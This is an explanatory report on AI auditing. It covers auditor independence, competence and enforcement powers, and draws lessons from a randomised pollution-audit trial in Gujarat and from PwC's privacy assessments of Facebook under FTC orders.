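# Independence, competence and enforcement powers in the auditing of AI systems

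## What an AI audit is and what it needs in order to work

An AI audit is a structured check of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. It produces a conclusion for customers, regulators, courts or members of the public who cannot inspect the system themselves to rely on. The company being audited is the auditee. Early audits mostly looked for racial and gender bias in software for hiring, criminal justice and face recognition. More recent proposals also cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and extend to concerns about cyberattacks, weapons and unintended system behaviour.

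An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as how often a chatbot gives usable help with a cyberattack. The result can serve as evidence in an audit, but to judge whether it is acceptable, the auditor also needs audit criteria, which may come from a law, the auditor or the auditee's own policies. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, applies "audit" to almost any assessment of an algorithm. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party. Even so, the British regulators acknowledge that without agreed standards an auditor can offer advice but not assurance.

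An audit that the American newsroom ProPublica published in 2016 shows the steps. It examined a scoring system, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicted which criminal defendants would offend again. The reporters had no contract with Northpointe. They compared the scores with what the defendants later did. Their criterion was that Black and white defendants who did not reoffend should be equally likely to have received a high-risk score. As Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, ProPublica found that the system wrongly flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants. The newsroom published that conclusion but had no power to make Northpointe change the software or to make courts stop using it.

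A different criterion might have led to a different verdict on the same scores. Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that no system can be fair by every statistical measure at once, so somebody has to choose among them on ethical grounds. Regulators also cannot easily act on the results of an audit if its criteria are vague. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest replacing the question "Is there bias?" with a narrower one, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of American fair-housing law.

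### Who performs the audit

By convention there are three kinds of audit. A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit. A business partner, or a contractor with a stake in the company, carries out a second-party audit. An outsider with no such stake carries out a third-party audit.

Researchers disagree about who counts as a third-party auditor. Raji and colleagues include the "ostensibly independent" firms that a company hires to audit it, and note that investigations by journalists do not conventionally count as audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues include journalists but exclude anyone under contract to the company being audited. The disagreement surfaced when pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a third-party audit. The company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors, and many researchers objected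 in an open letter.

The terms of an audit matter more than what it is called. Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This is usual in American schemes for organic food, children's products and company accounts. If the company also decides what the auditor may look at, and little happens after the audit, Raji and colleagues see hardly any difference from a first-party audit.

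An audit protects people only if the auditor is competent enough to find a fault and independent enough to report it, and someone has the enforcement powers to make the company act.

### Independence

Independence is freedom from ties to the auditee that could influence what an auditor looks for or reports. The most familiar tie is money. According to research that Raji and colleagues collected on vehicle testing, owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones and are less likely to return to a station that failed their car. Fixing the fee in advance does not solve this, since the auditor may still hope for the next contract. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay under such a limit, because there are so few companies to audit.

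Personal ties are a less visible influence on auditors. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Shareholdings are a difficult problem in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models own part of a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the auditee but allow other team members to hold them if they disclose them, because a complete ban could leave too few qualified people. Political and ideological leanings can also sway an evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats them as harder to identify and contain than financial conflicts.

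An auditor can take no money from a developer and still depend on it for access to its models. Outside evaluators see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and they may soften a finding to keep access to the next one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore count an evaluator as independent only if it can also run and repeat its tests and sustain the work over time. Of the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, those in which researchers designed the tests but others controlled the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

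The last tie is the company's influence over the audit's method. In the pymetrics study, the company helped frame the questions. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled its scope: ORCAA reviewed the documentation of a single candidate assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. Accountants often begin from a management assertion, a statement by the auditee about its own controls. That is a reasonable start, but an auditor who checks only the assertion can miss whatever the company left out.

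### Competence

Competence is the skill, staff, computing power and time an auditor needs to find a fault that exists. Access belongs here too, since an expert who sees too little will miss the fault just as a novice would. Brundage and colleagues sort access as follows:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to a system and study its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the model's written reasoning steps or the probabilities behind its answers.
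- White-box access opens up the architecture, the internal activity and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.
- Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including training data, source code, logs and company documents.

According to one account, as of January 2026 outside evaluators often had only black-box access and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. They often had only days for testing and seldom more than a few weeks, while certification in aviation takes months. Developers sometimes changed a model in the middle of a test. Probably a few hundred specialists worldwide did this work full time.

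Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let in some embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that these evaluators can examine risks in a company's internal systems and practices, which tests through an external interface barely cover.

Freedom from commercial ties does not make an auditor competent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public agency, regularly tests face recognition software, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. So for years it missed that software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Even trained professionals can interpret the same evidence differently. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who observed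 identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review improved the inspectors' accuracy and consistency in a randomised trial, which suggests that ordinary measures like these could also reduce some of the shortfall in AI auditors' competence.

### Enforcement powers

Enforcement powers may belong to the auditor or to a body that acts on the auditor's report. The first power needed is access to the auditee's systems and data. Auditors without it must rely on the auditee's goodwill or collect data themselves, at some legal risk. Facebook, for example, sent New York University researchers a cease-and-desist order over their study of its advertising. A regulator is better placed to get access. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago and found that they weighted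 the rankings towards hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions, rather than towards the cheapest rates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes requiring companies to share what evaluators need. It would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

Auditors often also lack the power to publish. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results; several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Some contracts allow publication but let the auditee redact the report, or remove information from it, beforehand. Charnock and colleagues would limit redaction to sensitive information and have the evaluator state whether any cut affects the report's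 conclusions.

Auditors also need the power to compel correction. In the same survey, 80 per cent of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65 per cent lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time. About half could not require specific changes before a system went into use. For frontier developers, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other channels have failed.

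Companies and auditors differ on whether audits should be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". In the survey, 95 per cent of respondents wanted the law to mandate audits, though many wanted this only for high-stakes systems.

### How the conditions combine

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30 of 100 AI systems have a serious fault and that auditors raise no false alarms. A strong auditor finds 80 per cent of the faults and reports 90 per cent of those it finds, and companies then fix 90 per cent of the reported faults. The corresponding figures for a weak auditor are 50, 40 and 30 per cent.

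| Invented figures, per 100 systems | Strong auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 24 | 15 |
| Faults reported | 21.6 | 6 |
| Systems with a clean report | 78.4 | 94 |
| Faulty systems among those | 8.4 | 24 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | about 11% | about 26% |
| Share of all faults corrected | about 65% | 6% |

Without an audit, the chance that a system is faulty is 30 per cent. A clean report from the strong auditor lowers that chance to 8.4 ÷ 78.4, or about 11 per cent. A clean report from the weak auditor lowers it only to 24 ÷ 94, or about 26 per cent, so a customer learns very little from that report.

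The factors multiply because a fault is corrected only if the auditor finds and reports it and the regulator then acts on the report. The share corrected is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 in the strong case and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 in the weak one. Raising just one stage of the weak case to the strong level still leaves most faults uncorrected. The share corrected would rise from 6 per cent to about 10 per cent with a more skilled auditor, about 14 per cent with better reporting, or 18 per cent with better enforcement.

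In real audits, a change at one stage affects the others. A legal right to documents makes faults easier to find and frees the auditor from having to please the auditee. Auditors who work with a company for a long time can become both more expert and more lenient, which may be why the evidence on forcing auditors to rotate is mixed. Where audits are voluntary, tougher consequences can discourage companies from commissioning them. Auditors told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that some companies would rather not look for problems they would then have to fix. Raji and colleagues raise the possibility that better access matters only when the auditor is also independent.

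### Audit washing and the diagnosis of 2022

Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system is safe or lawful. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* that a poor audit may be worse than useless if it draws attention away from a harm or excuses it. An audit can mislead in this way even if it contains no errors. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but the main complaint against the company was about how it had obtained its pictures of faces. HireVue's critics accused it of misrepresenting ORCAA's results while requiring readers of the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) write in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits also easily turn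 into "safety-washing".

Much of this diagnosis dates from 2022. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around the field that year, and three quarters of them described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present. Only 7 per cent of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The sample was small and mostly American, and only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Raji and colleagues reached a similar view by comparing AI auditing with thirteen existing audit schemes, from organic labelling to nursing-home inspection. All of the schemes gave auditors some access to confidential information. They considered the lack of such access the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing, and they also criticised lawmakers for relying on audits that companies commission and control.

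Legislators have since written several audit requirements, but some things have changed slowly. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, still called the field "muddled and imprecise", and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The two 2022 papers differed in part on remedies. Raji and colleagues favoured accreditation for auditors and a board to supervise them, whereas the survey respondents ranked accreditation among their lowest priorities. The evidence from other industries was firmer on how auditors are paid, and included a randomised trial among polluting factories in India.

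## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a randomised test of who pays the auditor

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to commission environmental audits since 1996. The state's High Court introduced the requirement after farmers sued the state government, accusing it of letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had about 20,000 plants to monitor, and its inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. In 2009 and 2010, four economists worked with the board to test a reformed audit scheme in a randomised trial. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, and writers on AI auditing cite it as causal evidence on how to pay an auditor.

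### The old system

An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. It measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, then sent a report to the plant and the board. The plant chose the firm and paid it. As safeguards, the court had required audit teams to have technical degrees and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off a firm that filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

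Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The board's review of the reports was mostly a formality. An industry group unsuccessfully asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board did not follow up on the reports.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some audits reportedly sold for less than half of that. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

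### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in the reformed scheme and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
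- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck", but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

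To score accuracy, the researchers first calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − college's reading) ÷ standard deviation of the colleges' readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on a common scale. The researchers averaged the gaps separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant the auditor and the college agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

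### Readings just below the limit

Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported, for example, that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found 59 per cent of plants above it. The auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit.

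| Dust readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings were widely spread, with no cluster just inside the limit. This ruled out two explanations for the bunching in the audits other than auditors making up numbers: plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could already meet. The colleges' readings also included more very low values than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just inside the limit was cheaper for an auditor than measuring and documenting a very clean plant.

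Under the old system, 56 per cent of the colleges' readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reform narrowed that gap by 23 points, cutting false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster of dust readings shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed system, so it is unlikely that the reform had simply attracted better auditors. It also means these firms already knew how to measure pollution, but the old system gave them little reason to do it honestly.

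### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence from other samples that the extreme readings were genuine.

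Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives a combined cut of 28 per cent in air and water pollutants, which hides this difference.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but mostly remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished violations, which made an honest audit a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when a plant was above ten times the limit.

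The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They caution that these figures rest on several strong assumptions.

### Why the trial does not isolate payment

Every plant in the reformed scheme got a randomly chosen auditor, a pooled fee and the possibility of a backcheck all at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The sample was too small to test each part separately, but Duflo and colleagues gave plausible, untested reasons to doubt that some parts would work alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee was too low to cover any measurements.

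There is weaker evidence on the effects of two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and re-measurement by colleges. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed scheme fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a college re-measured pollution at one of the plants they audited there, perhaps because they realised that someone might check the others too.

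The trial is therefore good evidence for changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked, all together. It does not show what pooled payment would achieve alone.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the changes took effect in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the board had not introduced on-site backchecks by 2019. Its officials reviewed the audit reports themselves. One former official said that the board had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie lists shortages of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors as possible reasons.

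The scheme now in use therefore differs from the one the researchers tested. Plants pay for their audits again, although they cannot negotiate the price or choose the auditor. Without backchecks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that new national rules also assign auditors to projects at random.

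### More inspections, same penalties

Alongside the audit trial, the researchers tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. They hired recently retired staff of the pollution board to make extra visits to a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. This raised inspections from roughly two to four a year per plant, while the penalties stayed the same.

The board cited the extra-inspection plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), reporting preliminary results for 3ie in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, suggested that inspections had little effect because any punishment was still several steps away.

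*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis by the same researchers, put more weight on which plants were inspected. The extra, randomly assigned inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the board planned itself, which concentrated on the plants it suspected of being the worst. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the board knew too little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

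Pollution fell in one experiment and hardly changed in the other, although neither made penalties tougher. This is probably because honest audits exposed the plants that the board was prepared to punish severely, while many of the extra inspections went to plants that faced little risk of punishment. More information about a company changes its behaviour only if someone is likely to act on it. The two studies also suggest that a regulator can gain by picking auditors at random but lose by picking inspection targets at random.

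A later trial in Surat changed the consequences of pollution directly. It covered 344 factories that were already installing devices to send live emissions readings to the regulator. Half joined a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, these plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. Since both groups were getting live monitoring, the difference probably came from the market and not from better information.

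### What AI auditing lacks

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, although they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits. Conditions in Gujarat also suited their remedy unusually well.

Pollution has legal limits and standard methods of measurement, so a college could check an auditor's reading with a site visit and some laboratory work. A few AI audits are almost as easy to check. For example, anyone with the same photographs can recount how often a face recognition system makes mistakes. But there is no agreed unit for how much a chatbot would help someone build a weapon, and two competent teams could design different tests and reach different conclusions. AI is easier to recheck in one respect, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. A second team can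 benefit from this only if the developer keeps the tested version and gives the team access to it.

Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms. Almost any certified firm could audit almost any plant. The market for recruitment software is somewhat similar, with many broadly similar products. But there are few frontier developers and few qualified specialists without ties to them, so a random draw could easily pick an auditor with a conflict of interest or too little skill. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as would probably be the case with a frontier developer. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them.

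The pollution board could punish plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten of those that later filed audits. AI auditors often have no comparable regulator to report to. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American agencies lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, and noted that a bill then before Congress called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Some newer AI laws carry penalties, but a developer that commissions a voluntary audit can usually ignore the findings.

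### What would carry over

To keep companies from choosing their own auditors, a regulator could assign auditors at random for hiring software, as Gujarat does for pollution audits. For a frontier model, it could instead choose from a short list of qualified teams without conflicts of interest.

A fixed fee would also work in AI, provided it covers the cost of the tests. The Gujarat researchers compared audit prices with costs, and the same check is useful for AI. If an AI audit is priced below the cost of the staff time and computing power its tests need, the auditor has probably not run them all. Some proposals would pay AI auditors from a common pool or through insurers, but the trial supports pooled payment only in combination with independent assignment and backchecks.

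Backchecks may be the most useful part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the auditor in advance which tests it would choose. This would be a clear change from some current practice. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on manufacturers' own tests on limited, retrospective data when assessing medical devices that use AI.

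Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to transfer to AI, because it requires a trustworthy measurement to check the auditor's against. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, so better incentives were enough to improve their reports. AI auditors may honestly miss a fault because their tests are too weak to find it. If the second team checked their work with the same tests, it would miss the fault too, and both teams would appear accurate.

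## PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook: an auditor working from the company's own account

Between 2013 and 2017, the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy practices against a list that Facebook had written, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured pollution against legal limits.

### The 2012 order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated Facebook after complaints from EPIC, a privacy campaign group, and other organisations. It accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Under the settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and obtain an outside assessment of it after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. In letters to members of the public, the FTC (2012) described the assessments as "privacy audits".

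Facebook chose PwC to do the assessments, subject to the FTC's approval, and PwC referred to Facebook as its client. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

PwC seems to have had enough staff and time. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that, for the first assessment, a team of thirteen spent fifteen weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. It reached the same conclusion in 2015 and 2017.

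Those two later assessments covered the period of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had built a survey app that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. The app also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all, and Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into the two-year period that PwC cleared in 2017. CBS News could not tell from the published assessment whether Facebook had told PwC about it.

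### How an attestation works

PwC carried out a type of audit called an attestation, in which the auditor gives an opinion on a statement by the company's management. It had four steps:

1. Facebook identified the risks to its users' privacy.
2. It wrote a set of "assertions", which were general statements about its privacy programme. One was that it gave personal information to outside app developers only for purposes it had told users about and "with the implicit or explicit consent of the individual".
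3. Under each assertion it listed controls, meaning the specific procedures that were supposed to make the statement true. By 2015, Facebook (2015) had nine assertions and 61 controls.
4. PwC interviewed staff, observed procedures and inspected documents to see whether the controls operated.

PwC then gave its opinion "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". A reader who skipped that phrase could easily mistake the opinion for a judgment of how well Facebook protected privacy.

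In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, who had previously worked at the FTC, calls this reasoning potentially circular because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies the programme on the strength of that assertion. She quotes a security expert who compares attestation to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert she cites contrasts checking that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords with the more demanding test of trying to open an account with a weak one.

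The same problem can arise with AI. A developer might state that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a reviewer could confirm that the tests took place without assessing their quality. European rules let platforms set some of the criteria for their own audits, and outside reviewers of AI developers' risk reports also start from the developers' own accounts.

An outside standard was available in the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a framework published by the American and Canadian accountancy bodies. Facebook said it had used the framework as a guide, but Gray found "no resemblance" between the framework and Facebook's assertions. That is too harsh, since several of the assertions, including the one about developers, closely follow the framework's wording. But the framework gives detailed criteria and sample controls under each principle, and Facebook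 wrote its own instead of using these.

The 2012 order required the assessor to judge whether the controls were suitable by explaining how they were appropriate to Facebook's size and activities and to the sensitivity of the data. Gray points out that PwC repeated the order's wording and added that Facebook's management had developed its criteria on that basis.

### What the controls missed

Facebook's controls over app developers show how a control can operate as described but give users little protection. In its description of the programme for the 2013 assessment, Facebook listed monitoring for misuse by developers, such as checks for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. The US Department of Justice (2019) later alleged in a complaint that an automated tool checked for the link but that Facebook did not review the policy itself. An assessor could therefore have correctly confirmed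 that the tool worked. Redactions hide which tests PwC ran on this control.

The complaint also describes a better test. In September 2013, during PwC's second assessment period, Facebook's own staff checked how much data a set of apps was requesting. One app had made more than 450 million requests in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee said Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". Facebook's rules already required developers to request only the data their apps needed, so an assessor could have compared the requests with that rule.

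The assertion about consent was also easy to satisfy. By default, Facebook shared most categories of a user's profile information with apps the user's friends had installed, and very few users found the settings that stopped this. Because the standard accepted "implicit" consent, Facebook could argue that anyone who left the default in place had agreed.

Gray lists other gaps in the assessments of Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order. The assessors apparently did not map where personal data went, check whether users understood what they had agreed to, or compare the companies' conduct with privacy promises made outside their official policies. She worked from heavily redacted copies, so the assessors may have done some of this work and described it in passages she could not read.

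### Findings that went nowhere

PwC found at least one important weakness. In 2013 it tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, which had access to user data, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether such partners followed its data policies. It still gave Facebook a favourable opinion. The public learned of the finding only in 2018, from a letter Facebook had sent to Senator Ron Wyden (Engadget, *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared*, 2018). Facebook had sent the FTC both confidential and redacted versions of the 2013 assessment, so the agency had presumably been able to read about the problem for five years.

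In 2015 the FTC noticed that PwC's assessment had left out companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, and asked what it had covered. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. When the FTC raised acquisitions again in 2017, PwC replied in a one-page letter that Facebook's description of its process was consistent with the assessment. According to EPIC, which obtained the correspondence through a freedom of information lawsuit, the FTC accepted the answers without further inquiry.

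A favourable assessment can protect a company from its regulator. Gray cites a 2015 case against LifeLock, an identity-protection company, in which one FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

### PwC's defence

PwC declined to comment on the 2017 assessment, according to The Express Tribune's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period*, so any defence of its work has to rely on the documents. The order asked for an assessor who used procedures "generally accepted in the profession", which include attestation. The accountants' rules recommended the outside privacy framework but did not require it. PwC also stated that management was responsible for the assertion, that PwC examined evidence on a test basis, and that it did not evaluate whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

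PwC also could not test what Facebook concealed. The Justice Department alleged that when developers broke the rules, Facebook considered how much money they brought in when deciding on a penalty, and that it did not tell its assessor. An auditor who sampled the written enforcement procedure might never have discovered this.

The defence is weaker on the sharing of friends' data, because the default settings were visible to anyone who looked for them and Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving apps this access. Gray adds that the attestation rules do not allow an assessor to leave out relevant factors that would change the conclusion. The FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, wrote in a 2019 letter, reported in Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019), that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors in this case and others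 by declining to approve them again, because they had been "insufficiently rigorous".

The FTC shares the blame. It had approved PwC, accepted an order that left "assessment" loosely defined, and received all three assessments.

### The 2019 order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, without admitting or denying the allegations. The new terms appear in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), and several respond directly to the weaknesses of PwC's assessments:

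- **Choice of assessor.** Facebook still selects the assessor, but a committee of independent board members must approve the choice, and so must the FTC. The Justice Department has the same right of approval. Facebook cannot remove the assessor without a majority vote of the committee.
- **Evidence.** No finding may rely "primarily" on management's assertions. The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence examined and explain why it is sufficient.
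- **Disclosure.** Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts. It must also report within 30 days when it confirms that an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users.
- **Reporting.** The assessor meets the board committee every quarter, partly without management in the room. If the FTC asks for the assessor's working papers, it must get them within ten days, and the assessor cannot withhold any as confidential.

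Gray had suggested that assessors report directly to the FTC. The new order adopts this only in part, because Facebook still submits each finished assessment. The FTC already had a say when Facebook chose PwC, but its approval is more useful now that it can check the working papers before deciding whether to approve the same firm again.

The order also replaces some of Facebook's own criteria with the regulator's. Facebook must now monitor outside apps through manual reviews and automated scans, test them at least once a year, and cut off developers who fail to certify what they use data for. It must base penalties for developers only on the violation, the developer's conduct and the law, which rules out leniency towards big advertisers. The privacy programme now explicitly covers WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. But Facebook still assesses its own risks and designs most of the safeguards against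 them.

The FTC (2019) majority defended the settlement by pointing to the new tools for the assessor and the agency, and to the personal liability that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would face for falsely certifying compliance. Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against it, objecting that the violations were a direct result of Facebook's advertising business. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) described that business as making money from mass surveillance. If he was right, even a rigorous assessor would be checking safeguards around a practice that the order left largely intact.

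### Results since 2020

The new order took effect in April 2020, and the consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under it. Its 230-page report, completed in 2021, was more critical than PwC's published conclusions. Protiviti called the privacy programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but found gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work". Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy.

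Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, reported that the public could not see what the gaps were because the FTC had redacted the explanation, along with the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed. Protiviti did test whether outside apps could reach data beyond their permitted limits, which is closer to testing a control directly than to reviewing a written policy, but its method is also redacted. Meta, as Facebook was by then called, said that the redactions protected confidential commercial information.

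Protiviti's criticism suggests that the new terms made a difference, but it is only one assessment. The assessor, the order and public attention all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much any single term contributed. A more candid assessment also does not prove that users' data became safer. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, told Swift that Facebook had made its platform more manageable for users but still collected data about what they said and where they went online.

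The FTC's power to tighten the order is in dispute. In January 2025, the agency issued a decision on its authority to modify the order, according to the case timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement.

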